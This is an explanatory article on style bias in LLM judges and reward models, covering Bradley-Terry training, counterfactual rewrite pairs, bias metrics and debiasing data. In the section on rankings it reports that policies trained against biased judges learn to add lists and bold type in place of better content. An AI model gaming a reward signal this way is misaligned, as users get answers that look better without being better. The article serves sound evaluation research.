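# Debiasing LLM judges by fine-tuning on counterfactual data, and what it costs in judging content

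## How LLM judges are trained and how they come to favour style

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores answers, or picks the better of two, in place of a human reader. Developers use judges because they are faster and cost less than people. But judges have a well-documented tendency to prefer longer, better formatted or more confident answers even when the content is no better. One way to reduce this bias is to fine-tune the judge on counterfactual data, meaning pairs of answers whose difference in style does not match their difference in quality. Whether the judge can still assess content as well after this training depends partly on how it came to favour style.

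LLM judges are used mainly to rank models and to train them. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard, ranks models by having each one answer the same 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares every answer with one that GPT-4 itself wrote (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *From Lists to Emojis*). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it writes more answers like those that scored well. The judge stands in for human raters, who could never read that many answers.

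### Two kinds of judge

A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often with reasoning. Any chat model can do this with a suitable prompt, such as one that shows a query and two answers and asks for "Response 1", "Response 2" or "Tie" with a short justification. Some developers fine-tune a model for the job. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) presents one such model and identifies the explanation as the advantage, because a person can read why the judge decided as it did.

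A reward model, or discriminative judge, outputs one score per answer and no explanation. Developers usually build it from an existing chat model. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, and replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, so its scores are meaningless until it is trained.

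In October 2024 the larger of these two reward models led RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a judge scores the better of two answers higher. The model scored 93.8%, against 92.7% for the best fine-tuned generative judge there and 86.7% for GPT-4o, which was only prompted. Those standings are two years old, but Liu and colleagues' explanation for the gap has lasted. They said that nobody had optimised general chat models for choosing between two answers.

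### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a query and two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The label may come from a person or another model, and it records which answer was preferred but not why.

To turn such labels into scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that item *i* beats item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If we write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, the expression becomes the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

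$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*q* is the query, and *A* and *B* are the two answers. Suppose a reward model scores *A* at 2.0 and *B* at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers *A* is about 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

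Training compares these probabilities with the labels. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose *A* and 1.70 if the labeller chose *B*. In the second case, training changes the weights to raise *B*'s score relative to *A*'s. This is repeated over tens of thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the process as logistic regression on reward differences.

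*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the formula assumes preferences depend only on score differences and do not form cycles (*A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, *C* over *A*), and that real preferences violate both assumptions. The formula still works well in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter model with seven alternative losses, none beat the plain Bradley–Terry loss on average, though several came within half a point.

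### How a style cue earns a score

This loss depends only on how well the model predicts the labels, so a feature of an answer gains weight if it helps with that prediction, whether or not it makes the answer better. The feature could be factual accuracy, or it could be a style cue, which is any feature of how an answer is written or presented, such as its length, its use of lists or its technical vocabulary. If answers with lists win more often than answers without them, a model that adds a little to the score of every answer with a list will have a lower loss than a model that does not. This is true whether the labellers liked the lists or something else that tends to come with them. A cue that predicts the label without making the answer better is called a spurious cue.

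Structured formatting predicts which answer people chose in many preference datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven such datasets for features that separate winning answers from losing ones, leaving out queries with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding. The two features that consistently predicted the winner were a direct, on-topic answer and structured formatting instead of paragraphs of prose. On LMArena, a site where the public votes between two anonymous answers, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, with length held constant. Movva and colleagues cannot tell whether the formatting caused the votes, but they note that a model can learn the feature either way.

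*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) counted how often annotators chose answers with certain cues in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used dataset that Liu and colleagues assembled for their reward models. The study measured length by token count and used GPT-4o to identify lists, jargon and vagueness in each answer. Only pairs in which one answer has a cue and the other lacks it can show a preference for that cue. In such pairs, annotators chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time.

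The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences. A reward model that could detect only whether an answer is a list would minimise its loss on the 65.5% pairs by giving every list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. The same calculation for jargon gives 0.18. If the model also scored content but kept the list bonus, it could prefer a worse answer. For example, if a good prose answer scores 1.0 for content and a somewhat worse list scores 0.6, the prose answer has a 60% probability of winning on content alone. The bonus raises the list's score to 1.24 and lowers the prose answer's probability of winning to 44%.

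A real reward model uses far more information than this, and its bonus for lists could be smaller or larger than 0.64. If the structured answers in the data won because their content was better, a model that measured content perfectly would give lists no bonus. If the model measures content imperfectly, it will use lists as a proxy for the differences in content it doesn't detect.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human preferences, but most of them came from models. In the first release of the collection, people labelled only 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs, about 17%, and GPT-4 labelled another 8,504. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled the remaining 59,539. It scored five answers to each query, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a later version with about 77,000 pairs, made after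 Liu and colleagues removed some that overlapped with RewardBench, and its proportions are nearly the same. Even the human labels are not all a matter of taste, since 6,709 of those pairs come from a safety dataset in which refusing a harmful request counts as the better answer.

So the 65.5% mostly reflects preferences passed from one judge to the next. Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature. It preferred the version with bold type 98% of the time, but the version with a list only 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. ArmoRM's preference for bold could therefore have carried over into the Skywork labels. The advantage of structured answers is harder to explain this way. Those answers may have had better content, or they may also have contained bold headings.

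### From a weak pattern to a strong preference

To find out how patterns like this small imbalance of 54 to 46 affect reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer, rewritten so that one has more of a chosen cue while changing as little else as possible. They tested length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), with 100 queries for each. Three people judged every pair, with the majority deciding, and reward models scored the same pairs. All the reward models were open, had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the Skywork data.

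They then calculated the point-biserial correlation between the difference in the cue and the preference. This is an ordinary correlation in which one of the two variables has only two values, such as yes or no. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no relation. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation was −0.12 with the human labels and +0.36 with the reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise this by calling the cues nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. That comparison leaves out the difference in sign, which seems more serious. With content held roughly equal, people leaned slightly against the cues and the model leaned clearly towards them. A model that had only copied its readers' taste would not favour the cues. More likely, this model turned a weak regularity in its training data into a much firmer rule.

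The formula suggests one way this can happen. A jargon bonus of 0.18 corresponds to a 54.4% chance of winning, which matches the labels. But a judge always picks the answer with the higher score, so if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with the jargon wins every time instead of 54.4% of the time. Real answers are never exactly equal, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it is strongest in close cases, where a judge is most needed.

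The two correlations warrant some caution. The people who judged the counterfactual pairs, mostly crowd workers, did not produce the Skywork labels. They also saw each cue in isolation, which may have made it more noticeable than in ordinary answers. The human correlation on the counterfactual pairs was substantially higher than in the training data for structure and lower for jargon, so an average over five cues hides considerable variation. A correlation also cannot establish that the training data caused the preference.

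An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to showing the cause, because they changed the data themselves. They deleted every example containing bold type or lists from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the rest. They then tested it on 200 pairs per feature that were identical apart from the formatting. The model scored the list version higher 51% of the time and the bold version higher 57.5% of the time. Next they added pairs in which the formatted version was the chosen one. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the rate for lists rose to 77.5%, and in a separate run the rate for bold rose to 88%. Even at 0.14% of the data, the rate for lists rose to 71.5%.

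The added pairs differed only in formatting, which makes them a much clearer signal than ordinary preference data. A 0.7% imbalance in another dataset therefore won't necessarily produce a bias this large. But the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a style cue from very few examples when nothing else in them explains the label.

The origin of this tendency is harder to trace in generative judges, because the companies behind the leading chat models do not publish their preference data. But the tendency is visible in the AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, where Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239. In a set of votes by human users of Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), the averages were 192 and 160. The gap is wider with GPT-4 as the judge, though the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different answers.

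A judge with such a preference distorts rankings based on its scores. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with a reward model that gave almost no credit for bold type and lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places and Llama-3-70B fell three. A policy trained with such a judge learns the style, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. Their 8-billion-parameter policies came to use more bold type and lists, and the increase was largest when the reward model kept scoring new answers throughout training.

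## When a style cue is a bias and when it is part of quality

Zhang and colleagues' policies wrote more lists because their judge favoured lists. Some lists help readers, so the increase is a fault only if the added lists didn't. Before training a judge to ignore a style cue, developers need a way to tell whether the judge's preference for it distorts the verdict or is one a careful reader would share.

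### Bias and error

A judge can pick the worse answer for two different reasons, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate them formally. They write the quality of answer *i* at its task as *Q*ᵢ. Features with no bearing on the task, such as tone or layout, go into *Z*ᵢ. *C* stands for the context of the comparison, for example the order of the answers or a note that most people prefer one of them. An ideal verdict depends on quality alone, while a real judge's verdict may depend on everything:

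$$\text{ideal: } f(Q_1, Q_2) \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } f(Q_1, Q_2, Z_1, Z_2, C)$$

A judge shows *judgment bias* if its verdicts change systematically when *Z* or *C* varies and the qualities stay fixed. It makes a *judgment error* if it misestimates quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that claims the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers this answer has failed at arithmetic, which is a judgment error and not a style bias.

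Earlier work often classed such failures as bias. CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, includes a "fallacy oversight" test that makes the better answer's reasoning faulty. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, kept this test when they ran CALM on newer judges, but they had to score it in reverse because, unlike in their other tests, a good judge should change its verdict.

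The distinction between error and bias matters for repair, since training on style will not teach a judge to multiply. In practice, though, the two failures interact. A judge that misses a difference in content falls back on style as a proxy for quality, so the same wrong verdict can be both an error and a bias.

The formula also assumes that someone has already sorted the features of an answer into *Q* and *Z*, but researchers sort them differently. Zhou and colleagues count "concreteness" as a bias, meaning a preference for answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues count "vagueness" as a bias, meaning a preference for many general claims over a few specific ones. A judge that prefers specific details is therefore biased according to the first list but not the second. The lists conflict because their examples differ. Zhou and colleagues add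 the details to a wrong answer, where extra decimal places don't help, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' vague answers omit details that a researcher had asked for. The same feature can therefore belong to *Q* or to *Z*, depending on what it does in a particular answer.

### Counterfactual invariance

The requirement that style should make no difference has an exact form, which comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They consider any model *f* that predicts something from a text *X*, and a feature *Z* that the analyst thinks should not influence the prediction. *X*(*z*) is the text that would have existed had *Z* taken the value *z*, with all else fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

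$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

apart from cases with zero probability. For a reward model, *X* would be the answer, *f* the score and *Z* perhaps the number of headings. Invariance then requires the same score for the answer with six headings and for the same answer with none.

Veitch and colleagues' experiments with product reviews show why a developer would want this. They trained classifiers to predict from a review's text whether readers found it helpful, using data in which only 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful. An ordinary classifier learned to treat a positive tone as a sign that a review was unhelpful. When the researchers tested it on data in which 80% of positive reviews were helpful, it did worse than chance. Classifiers trained to depend less on tone did much better on that data, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. Judges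 face a similar problem whenever they score answers from a new model whose style differs from the styles in their training data.

But invariance can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into a part that *Z* does not influence, a part that *Z* influences but that does not affect the outcome, and a part that *Z* influences and that does affect the outcome. Their example of the third part is the extra length and detail in an enthusiastic reviewer's review, which make it more helpful. An invariant model ignores the added detail along with the enthusiasm. They prove that such a model is not in general the best choice, even for a developer who does not know how the spurious association will change, because it excludes information that would be useful in every setting. Invariance loses no useful information only if the association is "purely spurious", meaning that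 the third part adds nothing to the prediction.

Veitch and colleagues write that each analyst must judge whether a given association is spurious for the use at hand. The mathematics defines indifference to style, but someone still has to decide, for each cue, whether a judge should ignore it.

### The argument for debiasing, premise by premise

The case for training a judge to ignore style runs as follows:

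1. It is possible to change the style of an answer without changing its content.
2. Style does not affect how well an answer serves the user.
3. So a judge's verdict should not move when only the style changes.

If the judge's job is to assess how well an answer serves the user, the conclusion follows, but each premise is plausible for some cues and false for others.

Premise 1 is doubtful for length. To illustrate their length cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues show a short answer about the benefits of exercise beside a longer rewrite. The rewrite adds mentions of jogging and cycling, a duration of at least 30 minutes a day, and an effect on cortisol levels. A reader can learn how long to exercise only from the longer version, so a judge that prefers that version isn't obviously biased.

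*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates length that carries information from length that doesn't. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178, mostly with filler. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version was the more complete one. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs, but they differed on the filler pairs. Soumik scored each judge by the share of filler pairs in which it preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, against −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the last two scores are hardly distinguishable from zero. Still, a judge can evidently recognise completeness without favouring padding, and a test made only of padded answers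 would not show whether debiasing had damaged its ability to recognise completeness.

Hedging is a harder case, because confidence is part of what a sentence claims. "This treatment works" and "this treatment may work" are different claims, and the evidence determines which is accurate. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, test for confidence bias by phrasing the wrong answer to a factual question as definitely established and the correct one as merely possible. The correct answer should still win, since the other is false. But hedging on a settled fact is a small defect, while hedging on an open question may be what makes an answer accurate. A judge that ignored confidence entirely could not mark down an answer for overclaiming.

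The premise that style does not affect how well an answer serves the user is doubtful for lists. Instructions that someone has to follow while working are easier to use as numbered steps than as a paragraph. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and crowd workers preferred it about as often. Soumik found a much weaker preference when he and a volunteer compared 30 pairs with the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose. Together they chose markdown 57% of the time, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people guessing. His sample is tiny and he was one of the two annotators, so his result can't overturn the larger study. The model that produced Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites was told to make the answer "more structured", and it may also have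 reorganised the material in ways that plain markdown does not.

How much a judge favors markdown also depends on the kind of question. On Soumik's scale, where +1 means that a judge always prefers markdown, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 for mathematics and 0.00 for creative writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.00 and +0.25. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions. A judge trained to give lists no weight on any question would ignore them even on technical questions, where they may help the reader.

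Whether jargon helps depends on the reader. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add technical terms to suit "a technically proficient audience", then asked crowd workers which version they preferred. The workers chose the jargon in 20.9% of pairs. That is good evidence about general readers with general questions, but a cardiologist asking about blood pressure may well want the precise terms. The wording of a query often indicates which kind of reader is asking.

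In some tests, the answers differ in quality only in their presentation. Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tone on CALM questions for which GPT-4-Turbo had written two correct and complete answers, one less clear and coherent than the other. When they put the clearer answer into a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical "typed decision model", a kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text, fell from 99% to 42%. This is a large failure, but the judge never endorsed a false answer, and a reader might reasonably find an explanation of algebra less clear in a frightened voice.

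So the argument works best for cues that help no reader, such as filler and invented citations. A weaker version, which requires only that style affect the judgment less than the difference in content does, covers far more cues. A list may well improve an answer, for example, but it should not make a wrong answer beat a correct one. A test can check this by adding the cue to the clearly worse answer.

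### Two targets

These disagreements reflect two different ideas of what a repaired judge should do. Under the *zero-effect* target, style should not change the judge's verdicts at all. Under the *human-effect* target, style should shift the judge's verdicts as much as it shifts those of human judges, and in the same direction. Soumik's test pairs follow the zero-effect target, because the expected verdict on each pair of equivalent answers is a tie, although he also compares his judges with the two human annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues explicitly adopt the human-effect target.

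The choice between the zero-effect and human-effect targets can reverse a diagnosis. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models favored the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people had nearly the same preference. This is the worst bias in the study by the zero-effect target, but there is little to correct by the human-effect target. The reward models favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to indifference, while people chose it in only 20.9%. A developer who wanted style to have no effect would leave the models' treatment of jargon alone, while one who wanted to match people would train them to favor it much less often.

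The human-effect target also has weaknesses. It depends on which people the researchers asked, as the jargon example shows, and it reproduces human failings. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, while the three commercial chat models tested as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A judge that matched people would be an improvement, but it would still choose the more flattering answer about half the time. Preference is also only a stand-in for what the user needs. None of these studies measured whether readers understood more or made fewer mistakes with one version than with the other.

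### Skew, miscalibration and bias sensitivity rate

Three measures recur in this literature, and they don't all presuppose the same target.

*Skew* is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the cue. For a reward model, with Δ*s*ᵢ as the score of that version minus the score of the other one in pair *i*,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$$

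where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Skew has no built-in target. Someone aiming at zero effect would compare it with 50%, and someone aiming at the human effect would compare it with the skew of human readers. (A perfectly invariant reward model would give both versions identical scores, and the formula would then yield 0%. Real rewrites always differ in small ways, so an indifferent model ends up near 50%.)

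*Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority. Using it assumes a demanding form of the human-effect target, because the judge has to match the majority on each pair and not just on average.

Suppose people prefer the ornate version in 50 of 100 pairs and the judge prefers it in 80. The judge's skew is 80% and the human skew is 50%, a difference of 30 points. The judge's miscalibration could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If it chose the ornate version in all 50 pairs where people did, and in 30 others, it would disagree with them 30 times. If it instead chose the ornate version in all 50 pairs where people preferred the plain one, and in 30 of the rest, it would disagree 70 times.

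A coin flip in place of the judge would choose the ornate version in about 50 pairs, which matches the human skew, but it would also disagree with people in about 50. Measured by skew alone, the coin would look fully debiased, even though the judge with a skew of 80% might agree with people far more often. Similarly, a third annotator in Soumik's study clicked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because Soumik had shuffled the positions, the clicks produced a nearly even split of 14 votes for markdown and 16 for prose. Soumik excluded the data, since the annotator had apparently not read the responses.

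Miscalibration can also mislead. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. A judge that always rejected the longer version would disagree with them in those 33.7%. A judge that chose the longer version at random in 33.7% of pairs would match the human skew but disagree with people about 45% of the time. The first judge would have lower miscalibration, even though it had only replaced a bias toward longer versions with a blanket rule against them. Both skew and miscalibration are needed to detect this problem.

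The human votes are also noisy. Each pair received three votes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a split of two to one. Three people tossing coins between the two answers would average 75% on this scale, or slightly less if they sometimes voted for a tie. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, excluding pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. The votes on length therefore show that people lean towards the shorter version, but the majority on any single pair is weak evidence of which version people prefer, and part of a judge's measured miscalibration is disagreement with noise. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, where Bharadwaj and colleagues did the voting themselves because the questions needed expertise.

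The *bias sensitivity rate* (BSR) is Zhou and colleagues' measure for JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of 12 biases. It starts from pairs in which people have labelled one answer as better. The judge gives its verdict on the original pair, a rewriting model then removes the cue from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, and the judge decides again. BSR is the share of initially correct verdicts that have become wrong:

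$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{number of verdicts correct before}}$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and 20 of those 80 verdicts turn wrong when the cue is added to the worse answer, its BSR is 25%. Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were originally correct, aiming to keep judgment errors out of the measure. BSR applies a form of the zero-effect target to verdicts, so scores may shift with style as long as the better answer still wins. This is the weaker argument from above. Because the cue is on the worse answer, BSR does not detect whether a judge has started penalizing answers for having it.

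### How biased judges are before repair

Ordinary reward models do poorly against the human-effect target. The four open models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had an average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five cues. It exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon and was about 15% for structure. Given the models' and people's skews on jargon, choices unrelated to people's would have produced a disagreement of about 49%, so the reward models predicted human preference on that cue no better than chance.

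JudgeBiasBench covers a wider range of judges. The last two columns of the table below count the verdicts that changed in each direction when the cue was present. JudgeBiasBench tested the generative judges on all 12 biases (4,504 pairs) and the reward models on nine (3,004 pairs), so figures for the two kinds of judge are only roughly comparable.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy on original pairs | BSR | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
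|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | generative | 83.4% | 11.8% | 444 | 222 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | generative | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | generative, fine-tuned to judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

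Weak judges tend to be biased, as one would expect if they rely on style when they lack knowledge. But the two reward models at the bottom of the table both have 8 billion parameters and nearly the same accuracy, and one has twice the BSR of the other. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore not enough to tell how much it relies on style, which is the best evidence that bias and error are separate quantities.

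The counts of changed verdicts suggest that the gap between these two models is wider than BSR indicates. Any rewrite will flip some close verdicts in both directions. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts turned wrong and 243 turned right, an imbalance that Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish from chance at the 5% level (*p* = 0.056). Its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, while the other model's fell by about 14. Much of the best judges' BSR may therefore be instability under rewriting, with little systematic pull from the cues as a group.

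For formatting, which the benchmark calls "beauty bias", the Skywork model's BSR was 20.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 22.1%, about double their overall rates. These figures may be too low. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard rewritten pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better, and in Soumik's comparison Gemini preferred markdown in 97% of pairs, more than any other judge. Gemini therefore probably discarded some of the pairs in which formatting sways judges most.

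Newer models do better on several of these cues. Yin and colleagues added each cue to a factually wrong answer and removed it from the correct one, with 500 pairs per cue. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time when the wrong answer had a confident tone and 97.6% when it had professional formatting, but only 78.8% when it had invented citations and scholarly phrasing. On that last test, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B scored 51.0%, about what guessing would give. Because these accuracies cover only the altered pairs, they count errors made by judges that didn't know the answer along with errors caused by style.

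The most recent comparison, by Lukassen and colleagues, separates bias from random variation more carefully. They sent every original prompt twice and measured how many more verdicts changed in response to a cue than when the same prompt was repeated. They call this excess a bias only if they can be confident that it is above 5 in 100. By this standard, each of eight typed decision models was biased in three to eight of the 12 tests. Five chat models from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased and hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Both kinds of judge tended to fail on the same prompts. Judging by the probabilities that the decision models also report, most of the cues mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of.

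## Building and checking counterfactual pairs

Both the measurements of judge bias described so far and the training meant to correct that bias depend on edited answers in which only the style is supposed to have changed. People rarely write such answers, so researchers have a language model produce them. The model usually changes more than it was asked to, and a judge responds to everything that changed.

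### Asking a model to change one thing

The procedure needs two prompts. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o first answered a query as helpfully as it could. It then received a second prompt containing the query, its answer and an instruction to make one change. For length, the instruction was "Adjust the original response to make it longer, but change *nothing* else."

The instruction to keep everything else fixed is hard to follow, as the facts added in the exercise example showed. Some of the other prompts don't include it. The jargon prompt is only a request for technical terms. The vagueness prompt is an instruction for GPT-4o to touch on a wider range of aspects without giving detail on any of them, which changes the content by design.

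*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) includes many of GPT-4o's rewrites, which show that a rewrite can change more than the intended attribute. GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever the prompt asked for. When asked to lengthen a scrappy list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it also tidied the formatting and added explanations. When asked to make a film review start with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". In another case, the assistant had originally asked for clarification because it did not know what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was told to make this reply more positive in tone, but instead it explained what the service does.

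The language model answered questions instead of rewriting them often enough that Reber and colleagues added a line to some prompts forbidding it. They describe prompt-writing as a cycle of generating rewrites, reading them and adjusting the prompt's wording. Reading is better for catching rewrites that lack the intended change than for catching small unintended changes.

### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) is Reber and colleagues' method for measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's score despite these flaws. It compares a rewrite with a second rewrite that reverses the change, rather than with the original. Both versions have been through the rewriting model, so both should have corrected spelling and tidy formatting.

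Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the score for answer *y* to query *x*, and let Re(*y*, 1) and Re(*y*, 0) be rewrites of *y* with and without the attribute. For an answer that starts without it, RATE calculates

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

If the original answer has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The estimate is the average of δ over many answers.

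One of the published examples is a film review full of typos that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". A reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made it start with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is therefore zero, which is surely the right estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would instead suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

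Reber and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

The proof that RATE gives the correct average rests on two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when adding the attribute as when removing it. The second is that these changes shift the score by an amount that does not depend on the attribute. Their average effect is then the same for both rewrites and cancels in the subtraction.

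The same assumptions explain why an indifferent judge should have a skew near 50% on RATE pairs. Any remaining difference in score comes from accidental changes in the two versions, which are drawn independently from the same distribution, so either version is equally likely to score higher.

RATE removes only the traces that rewriting leaves in both directions. The assumption about direction is hard to defend for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE for all five of their cues, and some of their prompts for the second rewrite make the compared versions differ even more. For jargon, they requested language that a non-expert can easily understand, so the test compares technical wording with deliberately simple wording. For vagueness, they requested more depth on the most relevant aspect.

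The second prompt they print for structure is a copy of the one for sycophancy, an instruction for GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. If they had used it, both versions would have kept their structure. It is probably a misprint, since people strongly preferred one version to the other.

### Four versions of one answer

Even a perfect rewrite gives only one kind of pair, in which the style differs and the content does not. Other tests need the content to change as well. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, use the query "Describe a type of bird" in their prompts, with a wrong answer that places the kookaburra in Korea. Combining correct or wrong content with plain or ornate style gives four answers:

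| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The kookaburra is a medium-sized bird native to Australia. Its call sounds like laughter. | **Kookaburra** – **Size:** medium – **Native to:** Australia – **Call:** sounds like laughter |
| **Wrong** | The kookaburra is a medium-sized bird native to Korea. Its call sounds like laughter. | **Kookaburra** – **Size:** medium – **Native to:** Korea – **Call:** sounds like laughter |

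These four answers can be paired in six ways, and each pair tests or teaches something different.

| Pair | Used as a test, it measures | Used for training, it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plain, correct ornate | Skew between two good answers | Indifference to formatting if labelled a tie; a penalty on formatting if labelled in favour of the plain answer |
| Wrong plain, wrong ornate | Skew between two bad answers | The same, for bad answers |
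| Correct plain, wrong plain | Whether the judge knows the fact | Sensitivity to content |
| Correct ornate, wrong ornate | Whether the judge notices the error despite the formatting | Sensitivity to content in formatted answers |
| Correct plain, wrong ornate | Whether formatting can outweigh an error | A preference for accuracy, for plainness, or for both |
| Correct ornate, wrong plain | Whether the judge penalises formatting so heavily that the error wins | A preference for accuracy, for formatting, or for both |

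Debiasing data often pairs correct plain answers with wrong ornate ones, because a biased judge gets these pairs wrong and the right label is clear. But the preferred answer could win because it is correct or because it is plain. Suppose a reward model adds *a* points for correct content and *b* points for formatting. The correct plain answer then scores *a* − *b* points higher than the wrong ornate one. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each training step on this pair raises *a* and lowers *b* by the same amount.

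If *a* starts at 0.4 and *b* at 0.64, the wrong answer leads by 0.24. The correct answer wins once each weight has moved by more than 0.12, but training continues because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and nothing in the pair indicates where to stop. After each weight has moved by 0.64, formatting has no effect, and any further training turns *b* negative, so the model begins to penalise formatting.

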